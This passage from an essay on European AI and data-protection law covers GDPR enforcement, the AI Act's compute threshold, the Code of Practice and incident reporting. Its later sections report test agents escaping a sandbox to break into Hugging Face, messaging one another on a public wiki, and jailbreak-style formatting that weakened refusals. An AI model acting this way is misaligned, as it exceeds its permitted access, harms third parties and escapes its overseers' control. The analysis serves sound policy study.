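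In the second scenario, another company deploys such a model. Each controller has to ensure that its own processing is lawful, so the firm that sells the CV tool should have checked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks. A small firm can't audit a large developer's training data, but it can ask questions and look up rulings. If the developer also sells a high-risk system, it has to state in its declaration of conformity under the AI Act that the system complies with data protection law, but authorities may treat this statement only as evidence.

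In the third scenario, the developer breaks the law during training but makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, provided that this involves no personal data. If users later enter personal data, the company running the model needs a legal basis for processing it, but the earlier breach doesn't make that processing unlawful. The developer may still be punished for the training.

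The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection in effect puts every language model in this third position, because it holds that none stores personal data. On this view, only the developer is responsible for unlawful training, and customers can use the model freely. That is simpler for customers, but it removes their reason to avoid developers who break the rules. The EDPB's approach keeps some of that incentive but requires checks that many small firms will find hard to do well.

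### Italy and ChatGPT

None of this guidance existed when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no adequate legal basis for the training data, produced false information about individuals and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

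In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI published more information about its training data and gave people across Europe, including those who did not use ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. It also asked users in Italy to confirm their age. It offered less on accuracy, saying that it was not technically able to correct false information and letting people ask for its deletion instead. Access resumed on 28 April.

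After further investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and failed to inform users properly. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media (Lewis Silkin, *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again*, 2025).

A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The annulment cancelled both the fine and the campaign order. The judge, Damiana Colla, did not clear OpenAI of the accusations. She based her ruling almost entirely on a procedural question, whether Italy had the power to decide the case (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine*, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where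 a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante first acted, but it later made Ireland its European base.

No court has decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT. Regulators have imposed few GDPR fines over generative AI products. PPC Land slightly overstates this when it calls the Garante's fine against OpenAI the only one ever imposed on the launch of such a product, because the Garante also fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025. Regulators have so far been better at using the GDPR to force quick changes to a service than to punish a large developer.

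### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its digital omnibus package. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Another, Article 88c, concerned legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI. A third would have created an exception for sensitive data in AI training, addressing the problem with scraped data that the Meta ruling raised.

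In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor objected to the narrower definition of personal data, and the member states opposed it too. The member states also opposed Article 88c at first, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described an April draft that rejected it. But on 21 October, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position that includes a version of the article. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White explained in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and would allow the use of sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards.

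How much the new article would change is in dispute. Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, called it "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group expects the law to presume that companies' interests outweigh people's rights, so companies would no longer have to show it, and points out that the safeguards mostly repeat existing duties. The change sounds smaller in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, which reports that the legal basis stays in Article 6 and people keep their right to object. Since the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest for AI in principle, the main change would be to the balancing step, which gives regulators the most room to say no.

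None of this is law yet. Parliament was due to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two can negotiate only after that. As of early December 2026, the existing GDPR still applies in full.

In comments among the papers of the Council of the EU, Latvia warned that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, an objection that matters for any activity-based regime. A company that wanted to analyse old chat messages might then face fewer legal obstacles if it used AI than if it used ordinary statistics, although the effect on the people who wrote the messages could be the same.

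### Dangers that involve no personal data

Technological neutrality let the Garante act four months after ChatGPT's launch. It only had to establish that OpenAI was processing the data of people in Italy, not whether the chatbot was a model or a system, or which risk class it belonged to. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the rules for the CV tool are still a year away, partly because the technical standards are late. The GDPR also works fairly well when models are copied. If a thousand companies download the same model and use it on customer records, each is a controller with the full set of duties, and fine-tuning the model doesn't release any of them.

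But the GDPR protects the people whom data describe, and some of the gravest dangers of advanced AI have little to do with personal data. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital was required to protect its patients' records and can be fined if it didn't. The criminal is breaking the law too, though he may be hard to find. The chatbot's developer has to handle the criminal's account data properly, but the principles of Article 5 don't cover whether the chatbot should have helped him. If he attacks the controls of a water pumping station instead, the target may hold no personal data.

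Data protection law gives some developers a limited incentive to guard against misuse. When a developer relies on legitimate interest, the EDPB suggests that authorities reviewing its balancing test consider whether it has put controls in place against deepfakes, phishing, disinformation and other harmful uses. These controls are one factor in weighing the interests of the people whose data the developer processes, not a requirement in their own right. A developer that can do without personal data doesn't need the test.

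The GDPR's incentives can work against safety. The more thoroughly a developer removes personal data from its training set, the less of the GDPR applies to it, however dangerous the finished model may be. A model trained only on virus genomes would contain no personal data, so publishing it would create no GDPR duties for its developer.

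## Which approach copes better with capabilities nobody predicted?

Developers often learn what a general-purpose model can do only after they have trained it. OpenAI did not train GPT-3 for programming, but its researchers noticed that it could write simple programs from a short description (Chen et al., 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). Users and engineers discover other abilities months after release, when they find better ways to prompt the model or connect it to new tools.

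Unpredicted capabilities are awkward for a product law that tests a product against its intended purpose. Suppose the model inside a CV-screening tool turns out to be good at breaking into computers. The firm tested how well the tool shortlists applicants, so its technical file contains nothing about hacking, yet the file may still be in order. The discovery doesn't trigger a new assessment, because nobody has modified the tool. Article 9 requires the firm to consider risks it finds through monitoring after sale, but monitoring how the tool screens CVs is unlikely to reveal this one.

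Laws on conduct do better in one respect, because they can cover methods nobody foresaw. The ban on breaking into computers applied to intruders who use chatbots before anyone had thought of that method. But the ban mostly takes effect after a break-in, while a new AI capability increases the number of people who could carry one out. Lawmakers can write more specific rules on uses, such as the Illinois law on hiring, only once they know the use exists.

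Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that legal duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Foreseeability cannot help assign duties for an ability that nobody foresaw, but control and capability still point to the developer.

### Duties on the model itself

Teichmann notes that earlier drafts of the AI Act dealt only with end uses. The final version added a chapter on general-purpose models, which applies regardless of what people build with them. Every provider of such a model has to document it, give downstream firms the information they need and adopt a copyright policy. The heavier duties in Article 55 apply only to models "with systemic risk".

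The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and can spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission. The provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

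The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of weights, the data, the kinds of input and output, and the model's reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

Lawmakers would rather have based the rules on capabilities, but a rule that applies only once somebody discovers a dangerous ability comes too late if the model is already on sale or its weights have been stolen. They use computation as a substitute because a developer can calculate it before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends computation thresholds for this reason and adds that they exempt everyone who trains smaller models.

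Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the weights and the computers that hold them against theft. None of these duties depends on an intended purpose, so if the model underlying the CV tool can hack, its developer is supposed to find out even if no customer has asked for a hacking tool.

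This resembles product law in that placing a product on the market triggers the duties. The duties themselves are closer to the accountability principle of data protection law, because the provider has to look for risks itself and keep evidence of what it did about them.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and European standards for these models don't exist yet. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, therefore wrote a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can follow to show compliance. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

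A company that signs the chapter must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with large cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The chapter also comes closer than anything else in EU law to a duty to look for the unpredicted. The company must search for risks that are not on this list, and its tests must include open-ended ones to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

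For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a model at a low tier might save a skilled attacker some time, while one at a higher tier might break into a well-defended company network without help. The company must forecast when its models will reach the next tier, run lighter tests at set points during development, and carry out a full assessment before release. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment and for tests that missed some of what the model could do. The company then sends the AI Office a report with its reasons.

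The company writes the tiers itself and decides what is acceptable, much as the CV firm does. But the AI Office sees the company's reasoning and random samples of what the model did in the tests, so someone outside the company is in a position to disagree.

The chapter has an exemption that could let an unforeseen ability go undetected, because each of its conditions depends on what the company already knows to look for. A company need not give outside evaluators free access to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, raise no new risk scenario that the company can reasonably foresee, and have no known difference that would add materially to the risk.

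The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was heading "down the wrong path", and no Chinese developer was on the first list, according to TechInformed. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must prove compliance another way.

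The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, with the same maximum fines that the CV firm faces (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small team to check the work of several of the world's richest companies. The Office also prefers to start with informal technical talks (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models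 under AI Act*).

### How long a compute threshold lasts

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is not a good stand-in for capability, because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling as developers find better data, network designs and training methods. A lab that needed a huge run to reach some ability this year may need a much smaller one in two years.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year, meaning that a developer needs between a half and a sixth of the previous year's computation for the same performance. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* come to roughly three or four times. The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned about human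 extinction from AI. For each level of ability, MIRI's analysis fits a line through the models that reached it with the least computation, then averages the lines using weights that the analyst chose by judgement.

If an ability first appears in a model trained with C operations, and the computation needed to produce it falls by a factor of r each year, that computation reaches the 10^25 threshold after log(C / 10^25) / log(r) years. The table applies this formula to three starting points and gives the results in months.

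| Fall in computation needed, per year | First reached at 2 × 10^25 FLOP | First reached at 10^26 FLOP | First reached at 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 5 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

The middle column is probably the most useful, because the largest training runs have now likely passed 10^26 FLOP. At a rate of three times a year, an ability that first appeared at that scale would be within reach of a model just under the EU's line after about two years. At MIRI's rate, it would take seven months.

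These times may be too short. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the measured gains come from scale, since some methods save a lot of computation in very large runs and little in small ones. If so, someone training below the line would benefit less than the averages imply. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI likewise estimates that gains from better training methods are severalfold a year, but warns against trusting the exact figures. Still, the basic effect is not in doubt, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies models that matched earlier ones with less training computation.

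Other factors also make the times too long. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the AI Act's threshold, like the 10^26 one in a since-revoked American executive order, counts only the computation used in training and ignores the computation used to run a model, which greatly improved o1's performance. It also cites three other ways to reach frontier abilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging a model in stages. The Code does ask companies to consider how much computing power users will have, but it applies only to companies above the threshold or designated by the Commission.

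Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including improved algorithms. This could mean lowering the threshold or raising it. To keep covering a particular dangerous ability as algorithms improve, the Commission would have to lower the threshold year after year, which would bring in more and more harmless models trained with the same amount of computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the method would fail if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a model with that ability. But the training computation of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a Commission that wanted to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise the threshold.

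The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the moment. A model that could break into hospital computer systems in 2026 might therefore not count as high-impact in 2029, even if hospitals were no better defended. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the models covered may change as society adapts to more advanced ones. That makes sense if hospitals fix their systems in the meantime, but the Act includes no check on whether they have.

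So the threshold is a poor way to contain a known ability, but it is much better at catching a new one. The first model to do something no model has been seen to do will usually come from one of the largest training runs, well above the threshold, where its developer already has a duty to run open-ended tests.

### Can a model be safe or unsafe by itself?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it.

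Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link. Someone asks a model for a polite message telling staff about a new expenses form. The text is harmless, and any office might need it. The harm is in the link, which the criminal adds afterwards and never gives the model. A developer could train the model to refuse all such requests, but then honest offices couldn't use it for these messages. The model can't be trained to refuse only the criminals, because nothing in the request distinguishes them from honest users. An attacker can also split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces.

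Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters that detect malicious links. They want evaluators to assess how much a model adds to what criminals can already do with a search engine and other software, and to use tests to warn defenders early. They also regard compute thresholds as arbitrary.

Khutsishvili (2025) makes a similar complaint in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, arguing that the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of models and neglects the institutions and settings that determine whether harm occurs. This is only partly fair, because the Code makes companies consider a model's tools, its number of users, how they release it, and how vulnerable the people or systems it might affect are. But a developer can consider only the settings it can foresee, and it has no power over most of them,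 so it can't, for example, install a hospital's security updates.

The phishing example is strong because writing a polite email takes no rare skill. Thousands of models can do it, and so can the criminal. The argument is weaker when the ability is rare. Suppose a model can find a way into a bank's servers that only a few dozen people in the world could find. It still matters whether the person using it works for the bank, but an evaluator can determine whether the model has the ability, given particular tools and computing time, before anyone uses it.

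### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic built a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Instead it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a finding about the model, made without knowing who its users would be. The model would have given a bank's security team and a ransomware gang the same answers, so Anthropic controlled the risk by choosing who could use it. Claude Fable 5, the public model of the same class that followed in June, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The case therefore counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that safety questions can rarely be asked about models, but it supports their view that much of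 the protection has to come from outside the weights.

A company has commercial reasons to call its own product too powerful to sell, so it matters how large the leap really was. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, which put it about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws.

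A regulator who had extrapolated the trend would have expected this level of skill in about November 2026, seven months after it arrived, and would have been wrong only about the date. The kind of ability was also expected, since the Code had listed cyberattacks among its four specified risks in July 2025. Seven months is short by the standards of most regulation, but it is a long time for a bank whose software has an unrepaired flaw, and a legislative amendment would have come much too late. Companies that write their own tiers and test at intervals during development can respond to an early arrival in days.

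No EU regulator could have made Anthropic do this, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August. The company tested the model, interpreted the results and chose the restriction itself. Another company with the same results might have chosen differently, and under the Code it would still be the first to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

### What tests can prove

All of this depends on informative tests. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, can't provide the assurance regulators want. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. A car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h will also protect them at 60, because engineers understand the physics that links the two. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a good score on one set of questions doesn't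 guarantee that a model will answer the next question correctly.

In one study, researchers took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark, on subjects such as suicide methods and drug smuggling, and wrapped each in 20 versions of the same instructions, with formatting differences as trivial as capital letters and punctuation. They put all of them to 11 freely downloadable models and had another model judge whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal. A model could refuse to explain how to smuggle cocaine in one format but explain it in another. Most models' safety scores varied by at least five percentage points between the versions, and the score of one, Mixtral 8x7B, varied by as much as 20.

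The experiment has limits. A five-point difference on 160 requests is only eight answers, so some of the variation could be chance. In pairwise comparisons of formats, typically only about a quarter of the differences were statistically significant. The models were also fairly small, with between 7 and 70 billion weights, and lacked the filters and monitoring of a commercial service. Still, if a regulator had approved Mixtral 8x7B based on tests in one format, that approval would have depended on the format as well as the model.

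Stanovsky and colleagues want regulators to set benchmarks aside and regulate application domains instead. In high-risk domains such as medical diagnosis, driving and legal decisions, a human expert would have to stay involved, and auditors would examine real outputs after deployment. In lower-risk ones, such as summarising text, users would get warnings. This would suit the CV tool well, because auditors could check its shortlists, but it would do very little about an unforeseen ability. A hacker doesn't work in a regulated domain and wouldn't follow a rule to involve a human expert. A general-purpose chatbot used mostly for summaries would stay in the lower-risk tier until somebody discovered what else it could do.

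They tested whether models reliably refuse, and for that one failure in 20 formats is bad news, because the user who finds it gets the instructions. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model *can* do something dangerous needs only one success, so she can try 20 formats, or 20,000, and keep the best result. If the model breaks into a realistic test network even once, it has the ability, even if its other attempts fail. She can also give the same test to last year's model and to human specialists, which is how a developer can tell that a new model is months ahead of the trend.

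A negative result is much weaker evidence. It shows that one team, with its own tools and budget, did not get the model to demonstrate the ability, and another team may find a better method. The Code's safety margin is meant to allow for this. For a known risk such as cyberattacks, a company can at least base the margin on how far earlier tests fell short of what users later managed. It has no such record for an ability that nobody has thought of, and the chapter leaves the size of the margin to the company.

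## What reaches a model that has not been released?

Developers mostly test for dangerous abilities before release, often with the safeguards switched off so that the tests show everything a model can do. Most of the AI Act's duties start only when a company places the model on the market, and the model may be in use long before then. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into another company's servers during a test, and lawyers still disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report it.

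### Before the market

The AI Act applies to an AI system once the provider places it on the market or "puts it into service", which can mean supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. A developer can train a model, test it for a year and delete it without acquiring any duties under the Act. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a trial of the CV tool on actual applicants. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a provider develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, even after they go into use.

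Academics may benefit less from these exclusions than companies that don't release their models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models or code alongside their papers may come under the Act. A doctoral student who uploads a small model could therefore have duties that a large developer avoids by keeping a far more capable model in-house.

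In Recital 97, lawmakers indicate that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses its model to summarise its own meetings would be exempt, but one that relies on its model to run customer service probably would not. Under the recital, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

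*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) relies on that last point. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He argues that companies rarely use bare models internally, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work, and adding them makes it a system. If a developer gives its engineers in Ireland a coding agent, it has put a system into service in the EU, and the model inside counts as placed on the market. The Commission's own guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

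On this reading, a developer could not avoid the Act by describing the work as research. Pistillo notes that the Act distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research, and he looks for the difference in EU chemicals law, which treats work as scientific if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but an agent that improves the training of the next commercial model would not be. He acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The particle collider at CERN is enormous but plainly scientific, and a method discovered out of curiosity can end up in a product.

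Pistillo calls the status of internal use an open question. But even his broad reading does not cover testing before any deployment, which is when the July incident began.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had detected the intrusion itself and that the agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whose agent it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agent had taken tens of thousands of actions over one weekend, and that the company's investigators later pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events.

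The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack, and the prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the prototype. It ran both models with reduced safeguards in an environment without direct internet access.

The agents nevertheless reached the internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, and compromised Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. They were trying to solve the test and had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The next day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face, which had already reported the intrusion to the FBI, according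 to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

The agents had been out for twelve days before OpenAI recognised them as its own, and there had been warnings before they got out. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI found that they had taken control of it and shut it down. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, one day before the agents reached the internet. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

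### The wiki

In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had already got out in the spring. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site'* (2026) reported that they had written about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. The agents used the site for two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered them.

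OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. According to Reuters, its leadership had by then known for weeks. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He would not say when the Commission had received it, which matters because the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI filed it under. The filing doesn't establish that OpenAI was obliged to report, since companies can report out of caution.

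### Did the AI Act require a report?

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside this duty because it happened during an internal test of an unreleased prototype. On his reading, Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and the reporting duty applies only to models on the market. He thinks the gap will recur, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He thinks aviation handles this better, because independent investigators cover accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

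One of the three arguments for coverage rests on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI contrasted it with a "pre-release" model, which suggests that it was already on sale. If so, Article 2(8) would not protect tests of it. OpenAI could reply that the prototype did most of the damage, or that the version of Sol it tested was not the one it sold. The second reply would be hard to maintain if the tested version had the same weights and lacked only the filters.

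Another argument is that the exception for testing in real-world conditions applies, because the test involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which suggests the trial must be planned. OpenAI had planned to keep its test out of real-world conditions.

The remaining argument concerns risk assessment rather than reporting. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission seems to be considering this argument. In October it asked for information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. People familiar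 with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far. The Commission would probably have to argue that a company selling one model with systemic risk must also manage the risks of building the next. That is a sensible rule, but Article 55 doesn't clearly contain it.

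Even if the reporting duty applies, it is limited to serious incidents. The Act's definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify if it exposed personal data or caused enough damage. The wiki messages hardly fit the definition, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, and the wiki messages fit neither category well.

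OpenAI reported the incident that caused less damage. It did not report another, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv also notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Companies can therefore decide fairly freely which incidents to report to the AI Office, at least until the Commission clarifies the rule. Küsters suggests that it could do so through the Code, through guidance on Article 55 or by setting up a separate reporting channel.

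### What the rules on conduct required

Data protection law can apply to the break-in whether or not OpenAI had released its models. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. The intruder need not be a person. If the breach affects personal data that the GDPR protects and could put people at risk, the controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, even if its investigation is still under way.

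But these duties fall on the victim. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that Hugging Face, not the attacker, would have to notify the authority and show that its security had been adequate. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, works the same way. Organisations it covers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Hugging Face could have met these deadlines without learning who had attacked it.

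Computer-misuse law was written for human attackers. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer intentionally, knowing that the access is unauthorised, but OpenAI's staff had tried to keep the models off the internet. Section 3 covers some reckless acts and treats causing an act as doing it. HSF Kramer doubts that it applies to someone who sets an agent loose, because the recklessness in question concerns the harm from a deliberate act against a computer, and nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were attacking Hugging Face. In the United States, the insurance law firm Clyde & Co says in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) that it is too early to tell whether anyone violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law.

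A human employee who had done the same to Hugging Face would have faced an obvious criminal case. When agents do it, a claim for damages is more promising than a prosecution, and it can rest on carelessness in designing or supervising the test.

The wiki is harder still. Anyone may edit the site, so it isn't obvious that the agents accessed anything without authorisation.

### Rules that mention internal use

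California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, explicitly regulates internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These duties don't depend on release, so they would cover a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, if it was large enough to count as a frontier model.

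SB 53's incident-reporting rule is much narrower. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the rule to the Hugging Face break-in and conclude that it arguably did not require a report. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

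The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had deceived anyone or just used every means available. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not escape, so the condition about the test's purpose is arguably met. The increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to show, because the break-in injured nobody and cost relatively little. New York and Illinois use the same definition in their own laws.

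Arnold and Llerena object that a report is meant to start an investigation, but a company may need an investigation to find out whether a model was being deceptive. They would require reports on events that reveal something new about a model's abilities or a failure of security, even if nobody has been harmed. They also warn that if companies have a duty to report only when they carry out a risk assessment, they will have a reason to do fewer assessments or less thorough ones. Lawmakers would need to set minimum standards for the testing.

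The EU's Code of Practice also covers models before release. Signatories may go ahead with developing, using or selling a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. When they report on a model to the AI Office, they have to describe how they use it, including whether it helps to develop, monitor or test other models. This last point matters because an AI that helps to build its successor could do a lot of harm without ever being on sale. However, the Code serves to show compliance with duties that start when a model is put on the market. It works well for a model that a company is about to sell, because the company has to look back over its development, but its requirements for a prototype that will never be sold are much less clear.

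Even if Article 55 had applied from the first day of testing, OpenAI could not have reported the break-in until 20 July, because it didn't know before then that its agents were responsible. A rule on how to run the test, such as a requirement to halt it after a warning like the one on 27 June, might have done more. SB 53 and the Code largely leave such details to the developer.

The rules on conduct applied as soon as the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, but authorities could use them only after the damage was done, and most of the clear duties fell on Hugging Face, the victim. Rules triggered by placing a model on the market apply later, and they will probably never apply to this prototype, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

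## Can a model be recalled?

OpenAI could deactivate the prototype from the Hugging Face break-in without affecting customers, because no customers were using it. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is technically just as easy if the developer runs it on its own servers. The developer only has to stop answering requests, and every user loses access at once. A kettle manufacturer, by comparison, has to trace its buyers and persuade them to send the kettle back, and many never do.

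The AI Act defines recall as getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it, and withdrawal as stopping its further supply. The two are nearly the same for a hosted model. Neither affects weights that other people have already downloaded.

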